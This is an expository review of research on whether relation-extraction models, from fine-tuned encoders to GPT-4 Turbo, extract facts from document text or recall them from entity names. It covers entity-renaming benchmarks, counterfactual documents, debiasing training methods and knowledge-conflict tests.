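Even a mild change to the names can lower a model's score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Ubiquitous Mentions for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, shuffled the different names of each entity among its own mentions. An article might then introduce a composer as "Moevs" and only later call him "Robert Walter Moevs". The facts stay the same, but ATLOP's F1 on the validation documents fell from 61.3% to 58.5%. The shuffle doesn't affect entities with a single mention, which are the majority in DocRED, so its effect on the others must be larger than the average suggests. After Zhang and colleagues also annotated words such as "he" as mentions, the same shuffle lowered ATLOP's F1 by only 0.4 points. A renaming test can therefore lower F1 a little for reasons unrelated to stored facts.

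### Renaming that keeps the entity types

Meng and colleagues designed a test that meets their own objection. Broad types such as "organization" are not enough for this, because the object of the relation "record label" has to be a record label. Their program renames a document in four steps:

1. It links each entity to its entry in Wikidata, for example the band Westlife.
2. It looks up what kind of thing the entry describes, in this case a boy band.
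3. It collects other entries of the same kind that have at least as many names as the entity has in the document.
4. It picks one of these at random and substitutes a different name for each of the original names. "Sony Music" becomes "Matador Records", and "Sony" becomes "Matador".

Dates and numbers have no Wikidata entries, so the program changes them by rule. Meng and colleagues made five renamed versions of every development and test document in DocRED and Re-DocRED, and called the new datasets Env-DocRED and Env-Re-DocRED. Over 92% of the entities received new names.

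They then trained three designs on the original documents, each with BERT and with a larger RoBERTa as its base, and tested them on the renamed documents. The designs were DocuNet, KD-DocRE (the "KD" of the table above) and NCRL, a variant of ATLOP that learns the NA class differently. All six models lost between 21% and 31% of their F1. The best one on Re-DocRED, NCRL with RoBERTa, fell from 79.3% to 57.0%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also scored lower on the renamed documents.

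These losses are large, but much smaller than those in the cruder tests. DocuNet with RoBERTa started at about 64% in both studies. It scored 8.1% when Chen and colleagues substituted unseen names, and 48.4% on Env-DocRED. Only about 5% of the renamed mentions in Env-DocRED occur in the training documents, so nearly all of its names were unseen too. Unfamiliar names alone therefore can't explain the drop to 8.1%, most of which is probably due to mismatched entity types.

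The table gives more detail for NCRL with BERT on Re-DocRED.

| Score | Original names | New names | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 | 73.8% | 51.2% | 69% |
| Precision | 84.6% | 81.5% | 96% |
| Recall | 65.5% | 37.3% | 57% |
| F1, entities that share a sentence | 76.4% | 59.9% | 78% |
| F1, entities that never share a sentence | 71.6% | 42.5% | 59% |

Renaming hardly made the model's predictions less reliable, but it did make the model report fewer facts. A model that relies on memorized facts would behave this way, because a randomly chosen band and record label rarely have a connection it could have memorized. So would a model that combines evidence from names and text. In designs like ATLOP, a relation has to score above a learned threshold, and a familiar pair of names may supply part of that score. Without that part, a relation stated explicitly may still pass the threshold,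 while one stated more vaguely falls short. If so, lowering the threshold would recover some of the lost facts, which could be tested without retraining.

The facts that the model still extracted after the names changed are evidence that it reads the document. Its stored facts about Westlife are of no use in a document about another band. Entity types still help. For example, if a document mentions only one country, a model can safely guess that every town is in it. But guessing from types over all pairs of entities would normally produce many false positives, and the model's precision stayed above 80%.

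The last two rows are relevant to the claim that DocRED requires models to combine sentences. With the original names, F1 is only 5 points lower for entities that never share a sentence than for entities that do. After renaming, the gap is 17 points. The model apparently connects sentences badly, which was harder to see with the original names. Part of the gap may have another cause, since a fact that spans sentences often depends on a third entity, whose name has also changed. Renaming also lowers F1 more in documents with many entities. According to lines that Meng and colleagues fitted to the results, each additional entity lowers this model's F1 by 0.24 points with the original names and 0.69 with the new ones.

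Meng and colleagues were somewhat surprised that renaming entities lowered F1 more on Re-DocRED than on DocRED, whose labels are far less complete. For this model, recall fell by similar proportions on both datasets, to 57% of its original value on Re-DocRED and 58% on DocRED. Most of the difference in F1 arises because precision fell by 3 points on Re-DocRED but rose by 2 on DocRED, and because F1 follows recall more closely on Re-DocRED, where recall is much lower than precision. Adding the missing labels seems to have left the models about as dependent on names as before.

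### Rare names and facts that depend on outside knowledge

The new names are also much rarer than the old ones, which makes the losses harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues counted how often each entity appears in Wikidata's facts, and in the Re-DocRED test set the median fell from 81 to 13 after renaming. The share of mentions that also occur in the training documents fell from 27% to 7%.

They treat these figures as a measure of the information models lose, both facts from pretraining and associations learned from DocRED. But rare names could also hurt a model that relies on the text. Most readers know that Sony is a company, whereas "Matador" could be a bullfighter. A model that doesn't recognize a name or its type has to work out the type from the sentence before it can classify the relation. Some of the loss may therefore come from weaker information about entity types, which a model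 can legitimately use as evidence.

Replacing names may also make some facts impossible to infer from the text. Some of the common sense that DocRED requires may be knowledge of particular places or people. Suppose a document says that a hall stands in Stockholm and mentions Sweden elsewhere, but never connects the two. Annotators can still accept Sweden as the hall's country. If the program replaces Stockholm with an obscure city and Sweden with some other country, readers can no longer infer the relation, even if the replacements keep the original entity types. Even a perfect reader would lose some recall.

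Swapping names only between equally well-known entities, such as Sony and Warner, would remove much of the first problem. One experiment comes fairly close to this.

### Counterfactual documents made from familiar names

*Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* presents CovEReD, a method that takes replacement names from the dataset itself. It first merges entities that share a name. For each remaining entity, it searches the other documents for an entity of the same type with a similar "relation map", the list of relations an entity takes part in and whether it is the subject or object of each. The candidate must also appear in similar surroundings, measured by comparing vectors for up to 16 words on either side of each mention. These conditions should prevent absurdities such as "Obama was born in Panthera leo". The method also rejects candidates whose names are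 too similar to the original, since "U.S." would not be a new entity for "United States". It keeps a finished document only if the changes affect at least 70% of its relations.

In one of the paper's examples, an article on *The Eminem Show* lists the album's singles. CovEReD replaces the album with *London Calling*, the rapper Eminem with Marilyn Manson, and the single "Cleanin' Out My Closet" with "The Ultimate Collection". A model had correctly extracted that "Cleanin' Out My Closet" is part of *The Eminem Show*, but it missed the corresponding fact in the new article, although the text states it in the same words. The new names make this relation seem unlikely, because "The Ultimate Collection" sounds like an album and *London Calling* is really by the Clash. A model that followed the text would still have extracted the fact.

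The paper measures pairwise consistency:

consistency = facts extracted both before and after the change / facts extracted before the change

KD-DocRE with RoBERTa, trained on the original Re-DocRED, had a consistency of 68.6%. The paper attributes the remaining 30% or so to bias toward particular entities and known facts. This somewhat overstates the bias, because not all the new labels are valid. In a manual check of 50 facts from the new test documents, 45 were plausible. A model that read perfectly would therefore score about 90%, though with such a small sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If it is 90% and KD-DocRE dropped all the invalid facts, it kept 76% of the valid ones.

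Meng and colleagues tested the same design with RoBERTa, and its F1 on Env-Re-DocRED was 56.4%. If its precision was near 82%, like that of the BERT versions, its recall was about 43%, or roughly 60% of its original recall. That ratio also counts facts the model found only after the change, so the model kept at most about 60% of its facts with rare names, compared with 68.6% with names from the dataset. Rarity may explain this difference, but it can't explain why the model lost so many facts when the names were familiar.

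CovEReD may also be the easier test, because it can leave up to 30% of a document's relations unchanged and replaces entities with ones that have similar relation maps. "United Kingdom" can replace "United States", for example, so a model that predicts "country" whenever the object is a well-known country will still be right, although a renaming test should expose that habit. Consistency therefore measures how well a model performs without particular facts more than how well it performs without help from names.

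### How the choice of names affects the result

In tests on single sentences, the drop in a model's F1 depends on how researchers choose the new names. Three groups renamed entities in TACRED and tested the language model LUKE. Its F1 was between 71% and 73% with the original names and fell to 45.0%, 44.4% and 63.8% with the new ones.

The 45.0% comes from *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023). The 15,509 test sentences of TACRED have only 420 different subjects, and one company, ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270 of them. To vary the names, Wang and colleagues replaced people and organizations with random ones from a list of over 900,000 names, taken mostly from Wikipedia, and called the resulting dataset ENTRED. Whenever the model still gave the right answer after a replacement, their program chose another name and tried again,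 up to 200 times. LUKE lost 38% of its F1, and the model by Zhou and Chen lost 34%.

A search like this finds failures even in a fairly reliable model. If each new name had an independent 0.5% chance of causing an error, 63% of the answers would fail within 200 attempts:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The drop shows how easily someone can find a name that fools the model, which matters if people may try. It greatly overstates how often an ordinary change of name would change an answer. The facts LUKE still extracted are good evidence that it uses the sentence, since it must have kept extracting many of them through a long series of different names.

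Some of the failures are plain mistakes. One sentence reported that the staffing firm Hollister Inc lost 20 of its 85 employees. When "Yoruba Academy" replaced the firm's name, LUKE labeled 85 as another name for the academy. Other failures are less clear. One sentence reports the testimony of Kercher's mother, Arline Kercher, about her daughter's death. With the new names, Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, the text still identifies one person as the other's mother, but it loses the shared surname, which was fair evidence of a family relation. The sentence is also odd now, because Matti is a man's name and the sentence describes a mother and daughter.

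The 44.4% comes from DREB, the benchmark that *Rethinking Relation Extraction* introduced in 2025. DREB also selects its replacement names, but by a different method. For each sentence, a program generates versions with other Wikidata entities of the same type. A model trained only on pairs of names estimates how strongly each new pair suggests a relation, and the program favors pairs that suggest one only weakly. It then uses the language model GPT-2 to pick the version that reads most naturally. The paper criticizes ENTRED for lacking a constraint on naturalness.

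In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) followed the ENTRED approach with names from Wikipedia, but LUKE fell only from 71.1% to 63.8% and a RoBERTa model from 70.8% to 61.5%. These losses are probably smaller because the researchers replaced each name once instead of searching for a replacement that made the model fail, though they do not say so. LUKE lost even less on other material, falling from 75.0% to 73.4% on sentences from financial reports and from 56.9% to 51.8% on biomedical text. How much a model depends on names therefore varies with the material, as it did in the name-only tests of Peng and colleagues.

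Replacing a name with a random one of the right type thus seems to lower F1 on TACRED by 10% to 13%. The loss was about twice as large in the documents of Meng and colleagues, even for entities that share a sentence. They changed almost every name in the document, including the names of entities that connect the two whose relation is being predicted.

### Why the two shares add up to more than 100%

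Chen and colleagues got about 85% of the normal F1 from entity names alone. Meng and colleagues got between 69% and 79% from documents with the entity names changed. The two shares can add up to more than 100% because many facts can be recovered from either the names or the text.

Let n be the share of a model's correct answers that it can reproduce from the names, and t the share that it can reproduce from the renamed text. The share that it can reproduce from either source is then at least

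n + t − 1

If the names alone are enough for 85% of the correct answers and the text alone is enough for 70%, then either one alone would be enough for an estimated 55%. If the figure for text is 79%, the estimate rises to 64%. This fits the earlier result that most of the models' predictions stayed the same after Chen and colleagues masked the evidence words.

The estimate is rough because both figures are ratios of F1 scores, not shares of correct answers, and the sets of answers may differ. Recall is a better basis, and Meng and colleagues' BERT models kept only about 57% of theirs after renaming. If the name-only test also left out unrelated pairs, the name-only share could be as low as 69%, and the minimum overlap would drop to 26%. The figures also come from different models and partly from different datasets. The name-only score is probably from ATLOP on DocRED, while the highest losses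 after renaming are from other designs on Re-DocRED.

Entity types complicate the calculation further. A renamed document and a name-only input both show that one entity is a person and the other a town, so some of the overlap is the same information counted twice. A better experiment would give one model the original document, the names alone and the renamed document for the same set of facts, then count how many facts it finds from names only, from renamed text only, from either alone, and only from both together. The last group matters most for the view that models combine the two sources properly, and neither ratio measures it.

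Still, the renaming results rule out the simplest version of each view. The model kept more than half of its recall at over 80% precision, which it could not have done if it ignored the text. But it would have lost much less if it had used names only to narrow down the possible relations, unless rare names and invalid labels account for far more of the loss than seems likely. For many facts, the model had relied on the names of particular entities for support it did not get from the text.

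### Training on renamed documents

If models depend on names because their training never penalizes it, training on documents where the names are no help should make them depend less on names. Meng and colleagues tested this by making a renamed copy of every training document and minimizing the sum of four losses:

L = L_original + L_renamed + α‖z − z′‖² + β Σᵣ D(pᵣ, pᵣ′)

The first two terms are the ordinary penalties for wrong answers on the original document and on its copy. The third penalizes differences between z and z′, the model's vectors for the same pair of entities in the two versions. The fourth does the same for pᵣ and pᵣ′, the probabilities that the model assigns to each relation r. D measures how far apart two distributions are, and the weights α and β set how much the last two terms count. Meng and colleagues kept the new names in the training documents separate from those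 in the test documents, so the models could not simply memorize them.

F1 rose by 7.5 to 9.3 points on Env-DocRED and by 11.4 to 12.3 points on Env-Re-DocRED, but fell by 0.8 to 1.8 points on the original documents. NCRL with RoBERTa kept 89% of its F1 after renaming, up from 72%. Most of the gain came from training on the renamed copies. For NCRL with BERT on Env-Re-DocRED, adding only the second loss raised F1 from 51.2% to 62.1%, and using all the losses raised it to 62.8%.

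Part of this improvement may come from practice with rare names, since the same program produced the training copies and the test documents. Meng and colleagues also report that the model's highest-ranked words agree better with human evidence, as measured by Chen and colleagues' mean average precision. That measure depends too much on the attribution method to settle the matter.

The CovEReD experiment avoids most of the problem with rare names, and its results are similar. Training on both original and counterfactual documents, rather than the originals alone, raised consistency from 68.6% to 88.3% and lowered F1 on the original test documents from 78.0% to 76.3%. To keep the comparison fair, the model made half as many passes through the larger training set. Only about 90% of the sampled facts were plausible, so 88.3% is close to what a perfect reader would score. The score may be slightly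 inflated, because the counterfactual training documents probably contain the same kinds of invalid label, and a model can learn to reproduce them.

A third model was trained only on counterfactual documents. Its consistency was 89.5%, and its F1 on the original documents was 72.4%, or 93% of the normal score. Stored facts would have been little help in training, because the facts in the training documents were mostly false in the real world. The model could still use types and the usual roles of familiar entities. Its score suggests that the text of Re-DocRED, together with such general clues, supports most of the answers for which ordinary models partly rely on particular names. Ordinary models could have learned to extract these facts from the text, but their training did not require it.

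The mixed model performs only slightly worse on original documents, but this does not prove that it stopped using names there. It may still rely on names when they are familiar and use the text more when they are not. That would be acceptable for most purposes, but the model could make mistakes when a document contains unexpected information about a famous person.

Training on renamed copies also helps with single sentences. MixDebias, the training method that *Rethinking Relation Extraction* proposes, pairs each sentence with a copy that has other names of the same type, taken from the training data, and penalizes the model when its predictions for the two differ. It also gives less weight to sentences whose relation seems predictable from the names alone. Removing this reweighting lowers LUKE's F1 on the TACRED part of DREB only from 62.4% to 62.1%, while removing the renamed copies lowers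 it to 45.8%. MixDebias improved the model by Zhou and Chen even more than LUKE, from 50.9% to 70.0%, only 2 points below its score on the original sentences.

### Corrections, noise and masked pretraining

Other methods are meant to weaken the influence of names without training on renamed text. The table compares some of them with MixDebias, giving LUKE's F1 on TACRED before and after each method is applied.

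| Remedy | Renaming test | Original sentences | Renamed sentences |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MixDebias | DREB | 70.8% → 69.9% | 44.4% → 62.4% |
| Subtracting name-only scores | DREB | 70.8% → 70.0% | 44.4% → 47.9% |
| Subtracting name-only scores | ENTRED | 72.7% → 74.6% | 45.0% → 61.7% |
| Adding noise to names | Mensah and colleagues | 71.1% → 70.4% | 63.8% → 66.5% |
| Masking names | Mensah and colleagues | 71.1% → 63.6% | 63.8% → 61.7% |

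The correction that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 subtracts from each relation's score according to how strongly the names alone suggest that relation, and it requires no retraining. It raised LUKE's F1 by 16.7 points on ENTRED but by only 3.5 on DREB. This may be because ENTRED's search favors names that pull the model toward a wrong answer, and subtracting the name-only score removes that pull. DREB favors names that suggest little, which leaves little to subtract, and the correction can't make the model better at interpreting the sentence.

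In its original tests, the correction raised LUKE's score by 17.4 points on the sentences with misleading names, where it was bound to help. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* points out that this selection also contains a much smaller share of sentences with no relation. A model can therefore improve its score there just by predicting relations more readily. Wang and colleagues also used entity types to rule out impossible relations, which may have contributed to the gain.

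Mensah and colleagues blur the names instead of removing them. For each word in an entity name, their model learns an average vector and a spread, and draws a random vector z from that range. It then replaces the word's original vector x with a mixture:

x′ = ½x + ½z

A second loss pushes z toward pure noise, so the model keeps information about a name only where it helps classify relations. LUKE gained only 2.7 points on renamed TACRED sentences, but the gains were larger for RoBERTa on TACRED (61.5% to 67.2%) and for LUKE on biomedical text (51.8% to 58.7%). Masking the names entirely worked less well than applying no remedy, on both original and renamed sentences, which is further evidence that names contain information a model legitimately needs.

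Peng and colleagues intervened before the model learned to classify relations. They collected about 867,000 Wikipedia sentences, each containing two entities that Wikidata connects, and trained BERT to give similar vectors to sentences with the same relation and different vectors to the rest. They blanked out each entity mention with 70% probability so the model had to rely on the wording, and left the others visible so it could still learn about entity types.

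With all of TACRED's training data, this raised F1 by 1.2 points on full sentences and by 2.3 points with the names hidden. The name-only score fell by 1.6 points on TACRED but rose slightly on Wiki80. Peng and colleagues did not test renamed sentences, so their results show better use of context but not necessarily less dependence on names.

The benefit was greatest when training data was scarce. With 1% of TACRED's training set, about 680 sentences, ordinary BERT scored 21.1% on full sentences and 22.0% on names alone, so it gained nothing from the text. After the masked pretraining, it scored 48.5% on full sentences and 35.0% on names alone. Names are apparently the easier clue to learn from a few examples, and a model that has already learned how sentences express relations needs them less.

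## Whether large language models extract relations or recall them

Nearly all the models discussed so far are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder such as BERT turns a text into vectors instead of writing an answer, and fine-tuning trains it further on labeled examples, here DocRED's. Researchers now often give the document to a large language model such as GPT or Claude and prompt it for the relations. Chen and colleagues obtained 53% F1 from names alone, but that result doesn't apply to these models, which could depend on names more or less than ATLOP does.

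A large language model has stored far more facts than BERT, so it could recall relations between obscure entities that BERT would have to find in the text. But it is also better at interpreting vague sentences, so it has less need of familiar names to support its answers.

A prompt can also tell a language model to report only what the document states. ATLOP can't receive such an instruction, and little in DocRED's labels would train it to do this. On ordinary documents, it is hard to tell how well language models follow the instruction, because their stored knowledge usually agrees with the text.

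A prompted model hasn't learned from DocRED that "Sweden" is usually the object of "country", which should make it less dependent on names. But it also hasn't seen DocRED's many unrelated pairs, which teach a fine-tuned model when to answer NA. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) describes how language models tend to report a relation between entities that have none. If the entities are famous, the model can easily supply one from stored knowledge.

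### GPT-4 on renamed documents

In 2024 Meng and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on Re-DocRED and on their version of it with changed entity names. The prompt included one or three example documents with their relations.

| Model and prompt | F1, original names | F1, new names | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one example | 13.7% | 10.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three examples | 16.0% | 13.0% | 81% |
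| GPT-4 Turbo, one example | 28.4% | 21.6% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 32.4% | 23.1% | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples, extended prompt | 34.3% | 25.1% | 73% |

GPT-4 Turbo kept about as much of its F1 as the fine-tuned encoders, which kept between 69% and 79%. It lost a larger share than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would fit the idea that a model with more knowledge depends more on names. But the scores are low and the GPT-4 figures cover only a fifth of the documents, so the comparison between the two GPT models is weak evidence.

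The extended prompt added a renamed copy of each example, a statement that both versions have the same relations, and an instruction to rely on the context and not on the entities alone. F1 rose by about two points on the renamed documents but by almost as much on the originals, so the gap only shrank from 9.3 points to 9.2. If the prompt had made GPT-4 Turbo less dependent on names, most of the gain should have been on the renamed documents. By comparison, training encoders on renamed copies raised their F1 on renamed Re-DocRED documents by more than 11 points.

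### A document that contradicts a known fact

Renaming entities keeps a model from benefiting from stored knowledge. A harder test keeps the famous names and changes the facts. Here is an invented example: "Marie Curie was born in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal. She lectured twice in Warsaw and died in Lisbon." In reality, Curie was born in Warsaw and died in France. The table shows what a model that only extracts and a model that only recalls would report for three of the entity pairs.

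| Subject and object | Extractor | Recaller |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie, Lisbon | place of birth, place of death | NA |
| Marie Curie, Warsaw | NA | place of birth |
| Lisbon, Portugal | capital of, country | capital of, country |

The last row doesn't distinguish the two models, because the document agrees with common knowledge, as most facts in a Wikipedia article do. When the document contradicts common knowledge, a third model might detect the conflict and report no birthplace. That would also be an error, since the document states one, but it would not put a false fact into a database.

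Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced a test of this type for models that answer questions from passages. They replaced the answer in a passage with another entity and measured how often the model still gave the old one:

memorization ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers that match the original fact, and pₛ the share that match the substitute. The ratio ignores all other answers. If a model reported Warsaw in 10 of 100 such documents, Lisbon in 30 and no birthplace in 60, its memorization ratio would be 25%, even though it missed the stated birthplace in 70 documents.

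Longpre and colleagues found that the memorization ratio rose with model size and fell when the model had trained on passages from a better search system. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) found much less memorization. Models trained with several passages per question had ratios below 3.6% on one dataset and 8.5% on another. In both studies, models relied more on memory when the passages were less likely to contain the answer. So a model that has stored many facts can still answer from the passages if its training rewarded doing so.

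Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, applied the test to relation extraction. They inserted the two names from one sentence into another that expressed a different relation between entities of the same types. To ensure that the model had a relation to recall, they kept only items for which it had given the original relation from the names alone. This selection step is a name-only test, but they used it only to filter items, not to measure how much a model can extract from names.

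They also tried several prompts. In one, they asked for the relation "based on the given text". In another, they presented the sentence as something a man called Bob had said and asked for the relation in Bob's opinion, because a question about an opinion is hard to answer from general knowledge. The table gives the memorization ratio for GPT-3.5 and for the much smaller Llama 2 7B.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
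|---|---:|---:|
| Plain question | 22.5% | 81.6% |
| "Based on the given text" | 24.6% | 83.5% |
| Bob's opinion, with an instruction to read the text | 15.9% | 72.8% |
| The same, with examples of true facts | 17.9% | 59.0% |
| The same, with examples of altered facts | 11.6% | 15.5% |

The most obvious wording, "based on the given text", did not help. Examples of altered facts helped most, especially with the smaller model. But the remembered relation is always wrong in this test, so a model could improve by learning from the examples to avoid whatever relation the names suggest, which would cause errors on ordinary documents. Llama 2 7B also still performed poorly, with an F1 of 36.9% under the last prompt.

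Zhou and colleagues found that larger models followed the changed text more readily than smaller ones, the opposite of the earlier result for question answering. Their models had learned to follow instructions, which may explain the difference.

They also tested what models do when the text doesn't contain the answer. In one of their examples, the text says only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and GPT-3.5 answers "yes" when asked whether he founded Microsoft. This case may matter more for extraction than contradiction does, because most entity pairs in a document are unrelated and few documents contradict well-known facts.

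Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*. GPT-3.5 chose "founder" over "visitor" as the relation in "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99". The researchers then replaced both names with placeholders and told the model that the subject could be Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, and the object Google, Microsoft or Meta. This time GPT-3.5 answered "visitor". The placeholders still show that the subject is a businessman and the object a technology company, but not which ones. The method lowered the memorization ratio in relation extraction by up to 17.6 points.

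*Rethinking Relation Extraction* states that large language models make the bias toward names worse, citing studies by Longpre and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Its own renaming experiments use LUKE and the model by Zhou and Chen, so they don't show whether this is true of newer language models.

### Invented names in recent tests

More recent evidence comes mostly from question answering. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote twelve questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article, with invented people, places, numbers and dates. Hand-written rules kept these coherent, for example by making the dead and the injured add up to the stated number of casualties. The researchers confirmed through web searches that the invented entities did not exist.

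All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a small drop in accuracy that nevertheless raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%. The questions closest to relation extraction are those whose answer appears in the text and changes with the names. On these, the models lost between 1.9 and 9.3 points, and the loss was statistically significant for six of the nine. Claude lost 3.1 points, which could be due to chance.

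Tighidet and colleagues also checked how often the wrong answers matched real-world facts. On questions that required reasoning, only 1.0% to 3.2% did. They conclude that models rarely skip the reasoning and recite a stored answer. But the test itself makes recitation unlikely. For example, the fictitious version of the article on the Apollo program removes the name "Apollo", so a model would have to recognize the disguised article before it could recall the real answer. The low rate is therefore little evidence about documents that keep the famous name, like the one on Marie Curie.

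Another of their experiments comes closer to that case. They replaced only some of the entities, so familiar names appeared next to invented facts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose toward half, then partly recovered when everything was fictitious. If unfamiliar names were the only difficulty, accuracy should have been lowest when everything was fictitious. This pattern suggests that stored knowledge about the remaining names interfered with reading, although a half-altered article may also just be more confusing.

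Some questions asked for information missing from the article, so the correct response was to decline. These questions resemble unrelated pairs. A model that answers from memory should decline less often when the article is about real entities, but the results were inconsistent. On reasoning questions of this kind, accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.2 points when the entities became fictitious, and most of the changes were not significant. This is mildly reassuring about the error in the Gates and Microsoft example.

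These losses are much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo's loss on renamed Re-DocRED documents. The models are newer, but the task is also easier. A question directs the model to one fact, whereas in extraction it must find the facts among hundreds of entity pairs. When entities were renamed, fine-tuned encoders mainly left facts out, and a model has less opportunity to do that when it is asked a direct question.

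*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reverses the extraction task by giving models facts as subject, relation and object and asking them to express these in prose. Some facts were true, some false and some about fictional entities. A language model, Kimi K3, rated the results from 1 to 5, and texts based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was the judge, the difference was three to four times as large, which is still modest. The facts concerned Czech and Slovak local knowledge, chosen because models are less likely to have learned it, so a test with world-famous facts could produce a stronger conflict between the input and what models have learned.

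Following the text too strictly can also cause errors. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested tasks in which a model must accept a false premise from the prompt and combine it with true facts from memory. Models often ignored the premise, but they also applied it where they should have used facts from memory. DocRED requires some of the same balance, because a model that used no outside knowledge would miss the facts that depend on common sense.

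### Scores on DocRED and other datasets

Ordinary extraction scores are only indirect evidence of whether a model extracts relations or recalls them. Sun measured about 30% F1 for GPT-5.2 on DocRED, but only 16% to 18% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. On DWIE, a dataset of news articles with more complete labels, GPT-5.2 scored 67.1%, which rose to 71.1% when a program added the facts that followed by rule from the model's answers.

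GPT-5.2 did far better on news articles than on Wikipedia text, which counts against the idea that it mainly recalls facts. However, the two datasets have different relations and were labeled differently, and well-known people and places appear in news too. The comparison shows that GPT-5.2's score of 30% on DocRED does not measure how well it reads, but it does not show how much of either score depends on names.

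Other low scores are even less relevant to whether models extract relations or recall them. The pipeline in *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025) reached only about 3% F1 on Re-DocRED's relations, but it had to find the entities itself and often produced no valid output.

Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, studied how well models trained on one dataset perform on another. They used single sentences with biographical relations such as place of birth. The training data came mainly from two sources. One was a corrected version of TACRED, labeled by people. The other, NYT, consists of newspaper sentences that a program labeled with facts from the knowledge base Freebase, whether or not the sentences state them. For example, one NYT sentence says that Henryk Tomaszewski died at his home in Warsaw, but is labeled place of birth.

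Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on NYT, scored an F1 of 87% on NYT but only 45% on the corrected TACRED, averaged across relations. Without training on either dataset, it scored 58% on the corrected TACRED. Training on labels that the text doesn't support thus made the model worse on a dataset whose labels people had checked. This supports the earlier suspicion that DocRED's labels can harm models trained on them, although DocRED has far fewer unsupported labels than NYT.

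In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, prompted without training examples, scored 58% on the corrected TACRED and 31% on NYT. The lower NYT score hints that the model wasn't answering from memory, since NYT's labels are known facts about the two entities and should be comparatively easy to recall. But NYT's relations are less clearly defined, which could also explain the lower score. Arzt and colleagues neither changed the names nor removed the text, so their results can't show how much the model used each.

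### Documents that models saw in training

Language models learn from web text that normally includes Wikipedia, so a model tested on DocRED has probably seen its articles. The model may know a fact from other sources, which would let it answer without the document. It may remember the article itself, which could make the text easier to interpret. It may even have seen DocRED's labels, which are public, and remembering them would let it copy the annotators' choices, including their omissions. GPT-5.2 scored low, so remembering labels probably did not help it much. An F1 score would not reveal whether a model already knew the fact or remembered the article.

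Recall is not a new problem, since BERT was also trained on Wikipedia. But larger models memorize more of their training text, so their good answers about a well-known article are weaker evidence that they extracted the relations from the document.

Testing on documents written after a model's training ended avoids part of the problem, because the model can't have memorized the text or learned about the events it reports. It can still recall many of the relations, since a new article about a flood in Bendigo will also mention that Bendigo is in Australia. A fair test would score new facts separately from old ones.

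Documents about invented entities provide a stricter test, since no fact about them exists outside the document. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated web-like documents about fictional events, with questions and answers, to study how models memorize training data. Such documents would also suit an extraction test. They report that realistic fictional text is difficult to produce. Once published, it can also end up in the training data of later models. The templates of Tighidet and colleagues reduce this risk because a program can fill them with new names for each new test.

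Fictional documents test how well a model extracts relations it can't recall, but testing what it does when it can recall them requires documents with real names and altered facts. *Context-DPO* (2024) describes one way to make these. A language model writes a description of a real entity that includes a true fact, and a program then replaces the object of that fact. The rest of the description stays accurate, so it gives the model being tested many cues for recalling what it learned about the entity.

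### The missing name-only test

No published experiment appears to have given a current language model DocRED's entity pairs without the documents. The nearest equivalent is *REAP* (2026), which tests whether models can recall facts without any text. Each prompt gives an entity and a relation, and the model must name the objects, such as the winners of an award. With prompts carefully designed for each relation, a model with 24 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 65% across relations, and one with 9 billion reached 51%. With a simple prompt, both scored lower and their scores were similar to each other.

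The amount a model recalls therefore depends heavily on how someone prompts it. A name-only test of DocRED would also be a different task, because it supplies both entities and leaves the relation open. This is easier in one respect, since the model doesn't have to produce a name, but the model does have to decide which pairs are related.

Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, show that recall also depends on the surrounding text. They compared direct questions about 1,742 facts with questions that introduced the entity through a short story. For example, instead of asking for a country's official language, the prompt described a traveler who had to fill in forms there. Nine open models generally recalled fewer facts this way, though in two of the three model families the drop was smaller for larger models.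 A model might therefore recall less when reading a document than when given only two names, in which case a name-only score would overstate how much the model relies on recall in normal extraction.

Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of personal name made no consistent difference. This is not evidence about renaming tests, because they varied the traveler's name, not the country's.

The prompt's instructions would further complicate a name-only test. ATLOP outputs scores for any input, but a language model given two names and asked which relations a document states can reasonably answer that there is no document. It would then score zero, even if it relied heavily on names when it had a text. If the prompt asked for a guess, the score would measure the model's knowledge of the entities, and a model with extensive knowledge may still follow the text when it has one.

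For these reasons the 85% from 2023 is not an estimate for current language models, and the same ratio calculated for them could be misleading. GPT-5.2 scores only about 30% when it lists the relations in a DocRED document. If a name-only prompt asked about each entity pair, the model might report relations that it leaves out of its lists, so its name-only score could be higher than its score with the full text.
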